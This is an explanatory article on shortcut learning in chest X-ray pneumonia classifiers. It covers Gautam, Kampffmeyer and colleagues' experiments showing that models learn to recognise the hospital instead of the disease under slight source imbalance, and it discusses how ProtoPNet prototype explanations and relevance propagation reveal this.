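# Michael Kampffmeyer and colleagues on shortcut learning in chest X-ray diagnosis

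## Why a chest X-ray model can be right for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model reaches correct answers by using a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the model should detect. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues studied this in models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays in *Demonstrating the Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-Ray Image-Based Diagnostics* (2022). They found that a model trained on images from two hospital systems can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, even when one hospital supplies only slightly more of the pneumonia cases than the other. Splitting the cases evenly between the two hospitals reduced the effect considerably.

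The paper appeared at the 2022 IEEE International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging. Its authors are, in order, Srishti Gautam, Marina Höhne, Stine Hansen, Robert Jenssen and Michael Kampffmeyer. All five listed UiT The Arctic University of Norway, in Tromsø, as an affiliation, and Höhne also listed the Technical University of Berlin. Kampffmeyer is a professor in UiT's machine learning group. He works on medical image analysis and on explainable AI, which tries to show why a model gave a particular answer. UiT's staff page *Michael Kampffmeyer* lists recent work on mammograms, liver scans and heart measurements. The pneumonia experiment is the first case study in Kampffmeyer's 2024 keynote, *From Post-hoc Explainability to Self-Explainable Models*.

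### The horse and the watermark

The best-known example of a shortcut comes from outside medicine. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and recognised horses well. They computed heatmaps, which mark how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. On some horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner that named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier could no longer recognise the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

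The tag was a copyright watermark. The photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the participants of the challenge noticed for years. The problem could not show up in the test scores, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and the watermark was just as useful for identifying horses in both.

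A second model, a deep neural network trained on the same pictures, did use the horse and rider, but it took a shortcut with aeroplanes. It relied partly on the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, which in aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue sky. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expression and could not answer when he couldn't see the face.

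### What a hospital leaves on an X-ray

An X-ray file contains more than the patient's chest. It often includes printed text, which may give the orientation, the time, or details of the patient, ward and hospital. Technicians place a metal token, called a laterality marker, in the corner of the frame to show which side is left or right, and hospitals use different tokens. Tubes, drips and pacemakers show up too. Even an image with none of these has passed through a particular scanner and chain of software. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that public datasets were resized and contrast-adjusted in different ways before release, which left each with characteristic patterns of brightness.

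Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a neural network could identify the hospital system from a chest X-ray. It was correct for 99.95% of test images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Laterality markers helped, but covering them would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

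The same thing happened inside a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its ward X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers later worked out that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of patients, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so the make of the scanner gave some information about the diagnosis.

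Chest tubes are a harder shortcut to detect because doctors everywhere use them to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. A model that relies on the tube may therefore pass a test at a new hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived and has no tube yet. Zech and colleagues warned about this.

### Two datasets and their labels

Gautam and colleagues used two public collections of chest X-rays. ChestX-ray14 comes from the NIH Clinical Center and holds 112,120 frontal X-rays. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released it with eight disease labels in *ChestX-ray8*, then extended it to fourteen. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced the second collection, *CheXpert*, in a 2019 paper of the same name. It holds 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital.

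Because the datasets were so large, both teams labelled the images using software that extracted labels from the radiologists' written reports, rather than by hand. For ChestX-ray14, the software searched each report for disease names, then used hand-written grammatical rules to discard mentions that the radiologist had negated or hedged. Without those rules, a report that called the lungs "clear of" three diseases would be counted as showing all three. CheXpert's software also used rules to classify mentions, but it labelled the hedged ones "uncertain" instead of discarding them.

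Uncertain cases matter a lot for pneumonia because they outnumber positive ones more than three to one in CheXpert's training set, with 15,658 studies marked uncertain and 4,576 marked positive. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, and an X-ray alone can only suggest it. Irvin and colleagues tested how well the two labelling programs detected uncertainty about pneumonia in 1,000 Stanford reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the NIH program scored 0.25 and theirs scored 0.82. So "pneumonia" does not mean quite the same thing in the NIH and CheXpert collections, and a model trained on both learns from inconsistent labels.

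Some labels are also wrong. Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 900 hand-annotated reports, and 89% of the pneumonia labels were right. On a separate set of reports from Indiana, in which pneumonia is rare, 44% were right. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report from a third collection that the CheXpert labeller marked as pneumonia, although it ends by reporting nothing "to suggest pneumonia".

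Researchers combine collections that differ this much mostly because positive examples are scarce. Of the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14, only 1,353 have the pneumonia label, and deep networks need a lot of examples. Pooling several sources is the obvious remedy, and it had produced some of the best results in the field. But it also lets the model learn which source an image came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify the source of images from four public collections, including these two, and it was right almost every time.

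### Two kinds of imbalance

A model's ability to recognise the hospital becomes a shortcut only when the hospital predicts the diagnosis. This happens when the share of images that show the disease differs between sources, which is called source label imbalance. Class imbalance, by contrast, is an unequal number of diseased and non-diseased images in the dataset as a whole.

Suppose a model classifies 2,000 X-rays from hospitals A and B without using the lungs, labeling every image from A "pneumonia" and every image from B "no pneumonia."

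| Invented dataset | Pneumonia images (A / B) | Other images (A / B) | Accuracy of the hospital rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imbalance | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 50% |
| Slight source label imbalance | 600 / 400 | 400 / 600 | 60% |
| Severe source label imbalance | 900 / 100 | 100 / 900 | 90% |
| Class imbalance only | 100 / 100 | 900 / 900 | 50% |

The first three datasets each contain exactly 1,000 pneumonia images and 1,000 others, so their overall totals would not reveal a problem. In the last dataset, 90% of the images show no pneumonia, so a model could score 90% by never diagnosing it, but information about the hospital would not improve its predictions. Gautam and colleagues kept the classes equal throughout and varied only the split between sources, so any change in their models' behaviour had to come from the split.

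### What earlier studies had found

Real hospitals can differ more than anything in that table. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH's. They trained models on each hospital's images and on the two combined, then tested them on images from the training hospitals and from elsewhere, including 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on images from hospitals they hadn't been trained on.

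Zech and colleagues scored the combined model by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It scored 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It is odd for a model to do better on a mixture than on either of its parts. This one did because, in the mixture, it could use the hospital each image came from to predict pneumonia. A rule that ranked images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. In Indiana, where knowing the hospital didn't help, the combined model's score fell to 0.815.

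To isolate the cause, the researchers built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the model scored nearly the same at the training hospitals (0.739) and in Indiana (0.732). When Mount Sinai had a 9% rate and the NIH 1%, the score at the training hospitals rose to 0.860 and the Indiana score fell to 0.650. At 9.9% and 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection had only 39 pneumonia images, but the score was significantly higher at the training hospitals than in Indiana for all four unbalanced sets.

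The extreme case came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that these groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their images without COVID-19 from another. Every difference between the sources was therefore a perfect clue to the diagnosis. They called this worst-case confounding, and Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning any pathology.

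Their replication used 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from ChestX-ray14. The models lost half of their predictive performance on images from other sources. Heatmaps highlighted laterality markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To test the markers directly, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predictions shifted with the markers, and by more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

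DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on a seemingly better dataset, in which both kinds of image came from the same region of Spain, but those models failed on outside data too. Some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, were just as easy to detect in the outside data, so a good score at a new hospital does not prove that a model relies on signs of the disease.

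Neither study had tried a small imbalance. In the COVID-19 datasets, each source supplied only one class. In the mildest unbalanced set that Zech and colleagues built, nine in ten pneumonia cases still came from one hospital. Someone merging two datasets might well notice and fix a split like that, but might just as easily miss one of 60 to 40. Gautam and colleagues set out to test whether the problem persists at these smaller imbalances, and they expected it would.

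### Explaining a black box

They also wanted to see what their models were using, and relied on an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a black-box model as one that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep networks are usually of the complicated kind. One response is to add a post-hoc explanation after the model has been trained. The other is to use a self-explaining model, whose explanation is part of how it computes its answer. Kampffmeyer's keynote distinguishes the two by timing, since a post-hoc method gives the prediction first and then the explanation, while a self-explaining model gives both at once.

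Rudin argued for the second approach in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly, she reasoned, would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can use entirely different features. Heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph for which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly identical.

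Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, which is the usual defence of black boxes. Rudin also reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. The evidence is strongest for tabular data, such as criminal records. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

Rudin's logical point applies most strongly to explanations that imitate a model from the outside. It is weaker against heatmaps that trace a model's own calculation backwards, and these have worked better than her argument might suggest. Post-hoc heatmaps exposed the horse watermark and pointed DeGrave and colleagues to the laterality markers. In both cases, the researchers then got firmer evidence by altering the images and watching the model's answer change. Gautam and colleagues sided with Rudin and chose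 ProtoPNet, a self-explaining design she had helped to create, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples from the training set.

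## How uneven data turned a pneumonia detector into a hospital detector

Gautam and colleagues trained the same kind of network eleven times, changing only which hospital supplied which images, to find out how little imbalance it takes for a network to detect the hospital instead of pneumonia. They called the NIH's ChestX-ray14 images H1 and Stanford's CheXpert images H2.

### Eleven mixtures

The researchers divided the NIH patients into groups for training (80%), validation (10%) and testing (10%), with no patient in more than one group. The training group had 1,099 pneumonia images, so they matched that number with 1,099 images drawn at random from the collection's thirteen other categories. They then took 1,099 pneumonia images and 1,099 others from CheXpert. Each training set used half of the resulting pool of 4,396 images, with 1,099 from each class.

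In the first training set, H1 supplied none of the pneumonia images and all of the others. With each new set, its share of the pneumonia images rose by 10 percentage points and its share of the others fell by the same amount, until it supplied all of the pneumonia images and none of the others. H2 supplied the rest. The name 60H1-40H2, for example, means that 60% of the pneumonia images came from H1 and 40% from H2. In that set, H1 supplied about 659 pneumonia images and 440 others, and H2 supplied about 440 pneumonia images and 659 others.

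Because of this mirroring, every training set had 1,099 images from each hospital as well as 1,099 of each class.

Each model was a ProtoPNet built on ResNet34, a standard image-recognition network, and trained for 50 passes through the data. From each run, the researchers kept the version that scored best on validation images mixed in the same proportions as the training images. Developers normally select models this way, but here selection, like training, favoured models that used the shortcut. A model that recognised only the hospital would score 90% on a 90-10 validation set.

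### Three tests that pull the hospital and the disease apart

Gautam and colleagues therefore needed test images in which the link between hospital and disease differed from the one in training. They built three test sets and ran all eleven models on each. In Test-100H1, all the pneumonia images come from H1 and all the others from H2. Test-100H2 is the reverse. In Test-50-50, each hospital supplies half of each class.

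| Type of model | Test-100H1 | Test-100H2 | Test-50-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital detector, "H1 means pneumonia" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Hospital detector, "H2 means pneumonia" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Perfect disease detector | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disease detector, 64% accurate at both hospitals | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A score of 50% on Test-50-50 could come from a hospital detector or from a model that has learned nothing. The other two tests distinguish them, because a hospital detector scores very high on one and very low on the other, while random guessing scores the same on both.

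### What the models scored

The models trained on the most uneven mixtures behaved almost exactly like the hospital detectors in the table. When nearly all the pneumonia images came from H2, accuracy was close to 100% on Test-100H2, close to 0% on Test-100H1 and 50% on Test-50-50. When nearly all of them came from H1, the first two scores swapped. A model that was merely bad at diagnosing pneumonia would get about half the answers right. To get nearly all of them wrong, a model must have learned to recognize something else very reliably, which in this test was the hospital.

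Between the extremes, scores on Test-100H1 and Test-100H2 moved in opposite directions as the mixture changed. Accuracy on Test-50-50 peaked at 63.89% for the model trained on data split evenly between the sources. Gautam and colleagues report that it fell significantly with even a slight imbalance, but they give no statistical test for this and print exact accuracies only for the balanced mixture.

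Even the best model was poor at detecting pneumonia. Kampffmeyer and colleagues suspected that this was partly because pneumonia is hard to diagnose, so they repeated the experiment with an easier task, training another eleven models to distinguish "normal" images, labelled "No Finding", from "abnormal" images from any of the other thirteen categories. Balanced sources again gave the best result, now 73.01%. The drift towards hospital detection was weaker, but it still appeared in every mixture except the balanced one.

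### Why a harder diagnosis makes the shortcut pay

Simple arithmetic, which Gautam and colleagues did not include, helps explain the difference. The rule "H1 means pneumonia" is right for 60% of the training images at 60-40 and for 70% at 70-30. The best disease model was right about 64% of the time on new images. So somewhere between 60-40 and 70-30, recognising the hospital starts to predict the label better than what the network could learn about pneumonia. For the easier question, where the best model reached 73%, this happens between 70-30 and 80-20.

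This comparison is rough, because 64% is a score on test images and a network can score much higher on the images it trained on. It also doesn't explain why a network would use the hospital rule at 60-40, where the rule is still worse than the disease model.

A network can use both the lungs and the hospital as evidence. Suppose the lungs in one image indicate a 45% chance of pneumonia, so the best answer from the lungs alone is "no pneumonia". If the image comes from H1 in a 60-40 mixture, the hospital multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance to about 55% and flips the best answer. In this mixture, the hospital determines the answer whenever the chance based on the lungs is between 40% and 60%. At 90-10, it multiplies the odds by nine and determines the answer whenever that chance is between 10% and 90%. These figures assume that the two clues are independent within each class.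 Few images fall in the doubtful range when a disease is easy to see, but many do for pneumonia, which is hard to see, so even a weak clue about the hospital can change many answers.

How easily a network can learn each clue matters too. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) made artificial pictures containing one or two crosses and added a small box whose position indicated the number of crosses. Both clues were perfectly accurate in training. An ordinary network quickly learned the box, and when the researchers reversed the box's position, it ranked essentially every picture the wrong way round. Other training methods did get networks to count the crosses, so that clue was learnable but harder than the box.

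The difference between these two hospitals is very easy to learn. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal features of a network trained only on everyday photographs. The classifier separated NIH images from CheXpert images almost perfectly. After the network had trained on X-rays without any disease labels, the same kind of classifier was right 98.9% of the time. When they trained a version with a penalty for encoding the hospital, the classifier was still right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

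### Wrong labels weaken one clue and not the other

Mistakes in the pneumonia labels make the problem worse. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 CheXpert images, 20 from each of six categories. Of the 20 images labelled as pneumonia, one radiologist agreed with seven and the other with three. They mostly relabelled the rest as no finding, fluid around the lungs or partial lung collapse. Rafferty and Rajan then checked the original written reports, in case the radiologists had simply been strict. At least one radiologist had disputed the label of 70 of the 120 images, and the report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. Most of the errors therefore seem to have come from the software that produced the labels.

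Twenty images is a small sample, and the radiologists did not check ChestX-ray14, so these figures don't establish the error rate in Gautam and colleagues' training data. But errors on a similar scale would matter for the experiment. If many images labeled "pneumonia" show no pneumonia, even a network that detects the disease accurately from the lungs will predict the labels poorly. The hospital rule would be unaffected because the researchers set the mixtures by label. At 60-40, the rule agrees with exactly 60% of the labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

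This may also partly explain why the "abnormal" question showed a weaker effect. One radiologist accepted 17 of the 20 "No Finding" labels and the other accepted 15. An image that the software wrongly labelled as pneumonia still correctly counts as abnormal if it shows another disease.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gautam and colleagues report one model for each mixture, with no repeated runs or error bars. Two runs on the same mixture can give different scores, because chance affects the network's starting weights and, in this study, the choice of images. Viviano and colleagues, who also tested models on X-rays where disease and hospital were correlated, trained each of their final models from ten random starts.

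The size of the test sets is a bigger worry. The H1 test set has 290 images, but for H2 Kampffmeyer and colleagues used CheXpert's own validation set and don't say how many images it contains. Irvin and colleagues, who created that set, describe it as 200 studies that three radiologists labelled by hand, but don't say how many show pneumonia. Later users of the set list eight pneumonia images: Bajwa, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) in *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics*, Bassi and Attux (2022) in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, and Bouaziz and Chebouba.

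With only eight pneumonia images from H2, Test-100H2 can hold at most 16 different images if both classes are the same size, and an evenly divided Test-50-50 can hold at most 32. The best score, 63.89%, doesn't quite fit that limit. It equals 23 correct images out of 36, and among test sets of fewer than 450 images, only those whose size is a multiple of 36 can produce it. Yet an evenly divided set of 36 would need nine pneumonia images from H2, one more than there are. The actual size is unconfirmed. The division may have been slightly uneven, or the authors may have put the set together in some way that they don't describe.

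If the score of 63.89% came from 36 images, each image accounted for almost three percentage points, and the 95% margin of error would run from about 48% to 78%. Because that range includes 50%, what a coin toss would score, it would be impossible to tell from this score alone whether the best model had learned anything about pneumonia.

The results at the extremes hold up despite these problems. Even with only 16 images, random guessing would get 15 or more right about once in 3,900 attempts, and the models came close to 100% on one test and close to 0% on the other, in both directions. The new result, for slight imbalances, is less certain because a drop of several points at 60-40 could reflect only two or three images. It is supported by similar results across neighbouring mixtures and in the second experiment. That experiment may have had a larger test set, since Bajwa and colleagues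 count 38 "No Finding" images in the same CheXpert data and Bassi and Attux count 26. Repeated runs on a few hundred test images would settle the question.

### The hospital, but not necessarily the text

Gautam and colleagues write that the models not only recognised the hospital but, at the extremes, used only the annotations, meaning the text printed on the images. The accuracies can't establish this, because switching from Test-100H1 to Test-100H2 changes the scanner, the image processing and the patients as well as the text that goes with pneumonia. A model that relied on any of these would produce the same scores. The angle of the X-rays could also have revealed the hospital, since CheXpert includes X-rays taken from the side, ChestX-ray14 does not, and Gautam and colleagues don't mention removing them.

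Networks trained to identify an image's source show how many other clues are available. Rafferty and Rajan built one using only X-rays taken from the same direction. It recognised every ChestX-ray14 image and 89.7% of the CheXpert images, and scored 0.993 out of 1 overall across four datasets. However, it was given the whole image, so it could have used printed text.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, removed most of that text. They took 100,000 images from each of the same four datasets and gave them the same file format, compression and size. Then they cropped each image tightly to the lungs and put black patches over the two top corners, where markings most often appear. Their best network still identified the correct dataset about 99.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Larger patches made almost no difference. In another version they blanked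 out everything except the heart and lung tissue, and accuracy was still about 99%.

Dack and Dai also tried to work out what the model was using. When they cut the cropped images into patches and shuffled them, which scrambles the anatomy but keeps the fine detail, the score fell only to about 98%. When they shuffled every pixel, which destroys the texture and leaves only the mix of light and dark, it fell to about 63%. They concluded that texture and pixel brightness reveal which dataset an image came from. Body shape also carries some information, since the model scored about 89% from organ outlines alone.

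Printed text could still have been the clue in the pneumonia experiment. Dack and Dai trained their networks to identify the dataset, so their results show which clues are available, but not which ones a pneumonia model uses. A network that could use either text or texture might well use the text. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides some evidence that networks focus on text. It examined vision transformers, a newer type of image network whose "attention heads" weight some parts of an image more than others. In one such network, a single head concentrated on printed annotations in 158 of 200 ChestX-ray14 images. However, Gautam and colleagues used an older type of network, and a head can weight a region heavily without that region changing the final answer.

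Gautam and colleagues based the claim on the maps their prototypes produced. A direct test would have been to erase the text, or swap it between hospitals, and see whether the predictions changed, as DeGrave and colleagues did with laterality markers.

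## How prototype explanations are made and what they showed

The evidence for printed text comes from ProtoPNet's stored examples, called prototypes, and from prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). Gautam and colleagues developed PRP to trace each match with a prototype back to individual pixels.

### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet to identify a bird much as a birdwatcher might, by noticing that its head looks like the head of a particular species. An ordinary image-recognition network first converts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds numbers, called channels, that describe what the network detected around that part of the picture. Gautam and colleagues used 128 channels.

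A prototype is also a list of 128 numbers, and each class has ten prototypes. The network compares each one with all 49 cells. For each cell, it takes the difference between the two lists in every channel, squares the differences and adds them up to get a squared distance, d². It then converts the distance to a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε, set to 0.0001, prevents division by zero. A perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.7, and the score approaches zero as the distance grows.

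The network keeps only the highest of each prototype's 49 scores, so a prototype counts as present if it closely matches any one part of the image. Each class's total is a weighted sum of these top scores. The weights start at 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes, and training later pushes the negative weights towards zero. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against one of its wing, and both scores counted towards the correct answer.

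So that people can view each prototype, the training procedure regularly replaces it with the closest-matching cell from a training image of the same class. The X-ray models did this after every ten passes through the data. Each pneumonia prototype therefore corresponds to part of a real X-ray labeled as pneumonia, but that part need not show a lung. Training favors prototypes that resemble something in images of their own class and nothing in images of the other. If one hospital supplies most of a class, the text printed on its X-rays meets that condition very well.

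The design loses little accuracy. Using ResNet34, the network in the X-ray study, ProtoPNet correctly identified 79.2% of bird photographs, compared with 82.3% for ordinary ResNet34. With two older networks, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary versions.

### Why enlarging the grid misplaces the evidence

ProtoPNet shows which part of an image matched a prototype by stretching a 7-by-7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the image and smoothing it into a heatmap. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, which may be too coarse to separate a line of text from the shoulder next to it.

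Stretching also assumes that each cell describes the pixels directly beneath it. A deep network mixes information from neighbouring areas at every layer, so by the last layer a cell can depend on a large part of the image. The heatmap may therefore highlight a spot next to the real evidence, or miss the evidence altogether.

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, illustrated the problem by training a ProtoPNet on the collection containing the watermarked horse photographs. One of its horse prototypes came from a picture with a watermark in the lower left corner. The enlarged heatmap covered the whole corner, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the text or the grass around it mattered, while the PRP map highlighted the text.

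### How PRP traces a score back to pixels

PRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to expose the watermark. That method divides a network's output among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. PRP starts from a prototype's similarity score instead of the model's final output.

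The method first assigns the whole score to the grid cell that matched the prototype best. The other 48 cells get nothing, because only the highest score affected the classification.

PRP then divides the cell's score among its channels, giving more to those in which the cell and the prototype are close. Each channel's share is proportional to 1/(δ + ε), where δ is the squared difference in that channel. Suppose there were only two channels, with squared differences of 0.1 and 0.4. The squared distance would be 0.5, so the similarity score would be log(1.5/0.5), or about 1.10. The inverses are 10 and 2.5, so the closer channel would get 80% of the score (0.88) and the other 20% (0.22).

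Finally, layer-wise relevance propagation carries these amounts down through the network to the pixels. For most layers, PRP uses a version that counts only positive contributions. If a unit with a relevance of 0.88 received contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from the layer below, it passes back 0.66 for the 3, 0.22 for the 1 and nothing for the −2. A separate rule for the pixels accounts for the range of values a pixel can have.

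Because PRP follows the network's actual connections, it can highlight several separate areas for a single cell. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2023) reported in the journal version, *This looks More Like that*, that an enlarged heatmap took 0.001 seconds and a PRP map took 0.71 seconds longer. The delay hardly matters because people use PRP after training.

PRP falls between self-explaining and post-hoc methods. The prototype scores determine the model's answer, but the PRP map has no effect on it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) classes PRP as a post-hoc visualisation method. Rudin's warning that a post-hoc explanation may not match the model therefore applies to PRP maps.

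### Why deleting prototypes did not remove a shortcut

If a model's decisions depend on a few visible prototypes, a shortcut might be removed by deleting the prototypes that respond to it. Gautam and colleagues tried this in 2021 on photographs of traffic signs. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training data and trained a ProtoPNet to distinguish five kinds of sign. The enlarged heatmaps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes were partly responding to the square, so the researchers removed those two and retrained the last layer, which sets the weight of each remaining prototype.

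| Stage | Accuracy on stop signs with the square | Accuracy on stop signs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 6.5% |
| Two prototypes removed | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Last layer retrained | 88.8% | 38.2% |

Removing the prototypes seemed to work until the last layer was retrained. Retraining that layer only changes its weights. It can't create new prototypes or change what the network detects, so the other eight prototypes must already have contained information about the square.

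This is possible because a prototype is a list of 128 numbers, which can encode both a yellow square and the lettering of a stop sign. Deleting a prototype removes one comparison but leaves the layers that detect the square, and every other prototype still uses their output.

The researchers found the same thing when only half of the training stop signs had the square. Accuracy on marked signs stayed at 100% after they removed the two prototypes that the enlarged heatmaps pointed to. PRP maps showed that this was because all ten prototypes responded to the square to some extent. In a third version, they put the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The trained model then recognised only 1% of marked stop signs. Deleting the one suspicious prototype raised this to 6.5%, but retraining then lowered it to 2.5%.

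Retraining on images without the yellow square might have worked better, since retraining on marked images encouraged the model to use the square again. The researchers concluded that cleaning the data was better than pruning the model. They did not try pruning on the X-ray models, but a hospital detector would probably be at least as hard to fix, because X-rays from different hospitals differ by much more than a yellow square.

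### What the X-ray maps showed

In the model trained on the 90H1-10H2 mixture, one "non-pneumonia" prototype responded to several kinds of printed text. Gautam and colleagues displayed the four training images that matched it best, and the PRP maps highlighted annotations from the Stanford images (H2). H2 supplied 90% of the non-pneumonia images in that mixture, so its text was good evidence against a pneumonia label.

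To get an overview of each model, they overlaid the maps of all the prototypes in a class. When the sources were balanced, the combined maps strongly highlighted the centre of the image for both classes. At a 60-40 split, the maps already highlighted printed text, and as the imbalance grew, they highlighted the text more and the centre less.

These maps help support the claim about slight imbalances, because the prototypes come from training images and so don't depend on the very small test sets. But the maps represent only one trained model per mixture, and the researchers judged them by eye. A map that highlights text also doesn't show how many diagnoses the text changed. A model that concentrates on the centre of a chest X-ray isn't necessarily detecting pneumonia, because that area contains the heart and spine as well as much of the lungs.

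Some prototypes responded to medical equipment, including chest tubes, drips and glucose bottles. Even in the balanced model, one non-pneumonia prototype highlighted a chest tube. The non-pneumonia categories included collapsed lung, which chest tubes treat. A tube is therefore evidence against a pneumonia label at either hospital, and balancing the hospitals does not change that. Gautam and colleagues warned that such a model could wrongly treat the absence of a tube as a sign of pneumonia. They gave examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how much the balanced model relied on equipment.

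### Measuring whether the maps are right

Gautam and colleagues also tested how well the maps identified the pixels that mattered. For each map, they kept the most relevant half of the pixels, replaced the rest with random values and recalculated the similarity score. If the map is faithful, the score shouldn't fall much.

Average Drop is the average percentage by which the score falls, with any rise counted as zero. Average Increase is the percentage of cases in which the score rises, which can happen when the replaced pixels were making the match worse. For example, if one score falls from 4 to 3 and another rises from 4 to 5, the Average Drop is 12.5% and the Average Increase is 50%. A good map has a low Average Drop and a high Average Increase.

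| Measure | Model | PRP | Enlarged heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | Balanced, 50H1-50H2 | 48.37% | 52.58% |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | All pneumonia from H1 | 12.92% | 12.47% |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | All pneumonia from H2 | 9.70% | 13.07% |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | Balanced, 50H1-50H2 | 22.08% | 20.06% |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | All pneumonia from H1 | 48.10% | 45.65% |
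| Average Increase (higher is better) | All pneumonia from H2 | 43.58% | 38.44% |

PRP did better in five of the six comparisons, by two to five points. The differences are small, and the paper reports no margins of error.

Both kinds of map did much worse on the balanced model, the only one meant to detect pneumonia, than on the two hospital detectors. Replacing half of the image reduced the balanced model's similarity by about half. Gautam and colleagues don't discuss this difference. It may be because printed text is small and sharp, so a map can easily keep all of it, while signs of pneumonia are faint and spread across the lungs. The balanced model's scores might also be more sensitive to noise.

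### An independent test

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested PRP on photographs of birds and cars. They used ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that feeds prototype comparisons into a decision tree. They blacked out the most relevant pixels, up to 2% of the image, instead of keeping them, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. If the map is faithful, little of the score should remain.

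They compared PRP with enlarged heatmaps and with SmoothGrads, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the results over several noisy copies of the image. A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), added random maps as a baseline. It gives these averages for test images:

| Model and photographs | Enlarged heatmap | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random map |
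|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with ResNet50, birds | 71% | 61% | 66% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG19, birds | 74% | 70% | 68% | 94% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet50, cars | 88% | 68% | 71% | 94% |
| ProtoTree with ResNet50, birds | 95% | 65% | 82% | 98% |
| ProtoTree with ResNet50, cars | 91% | 71% | 84% | 97% |

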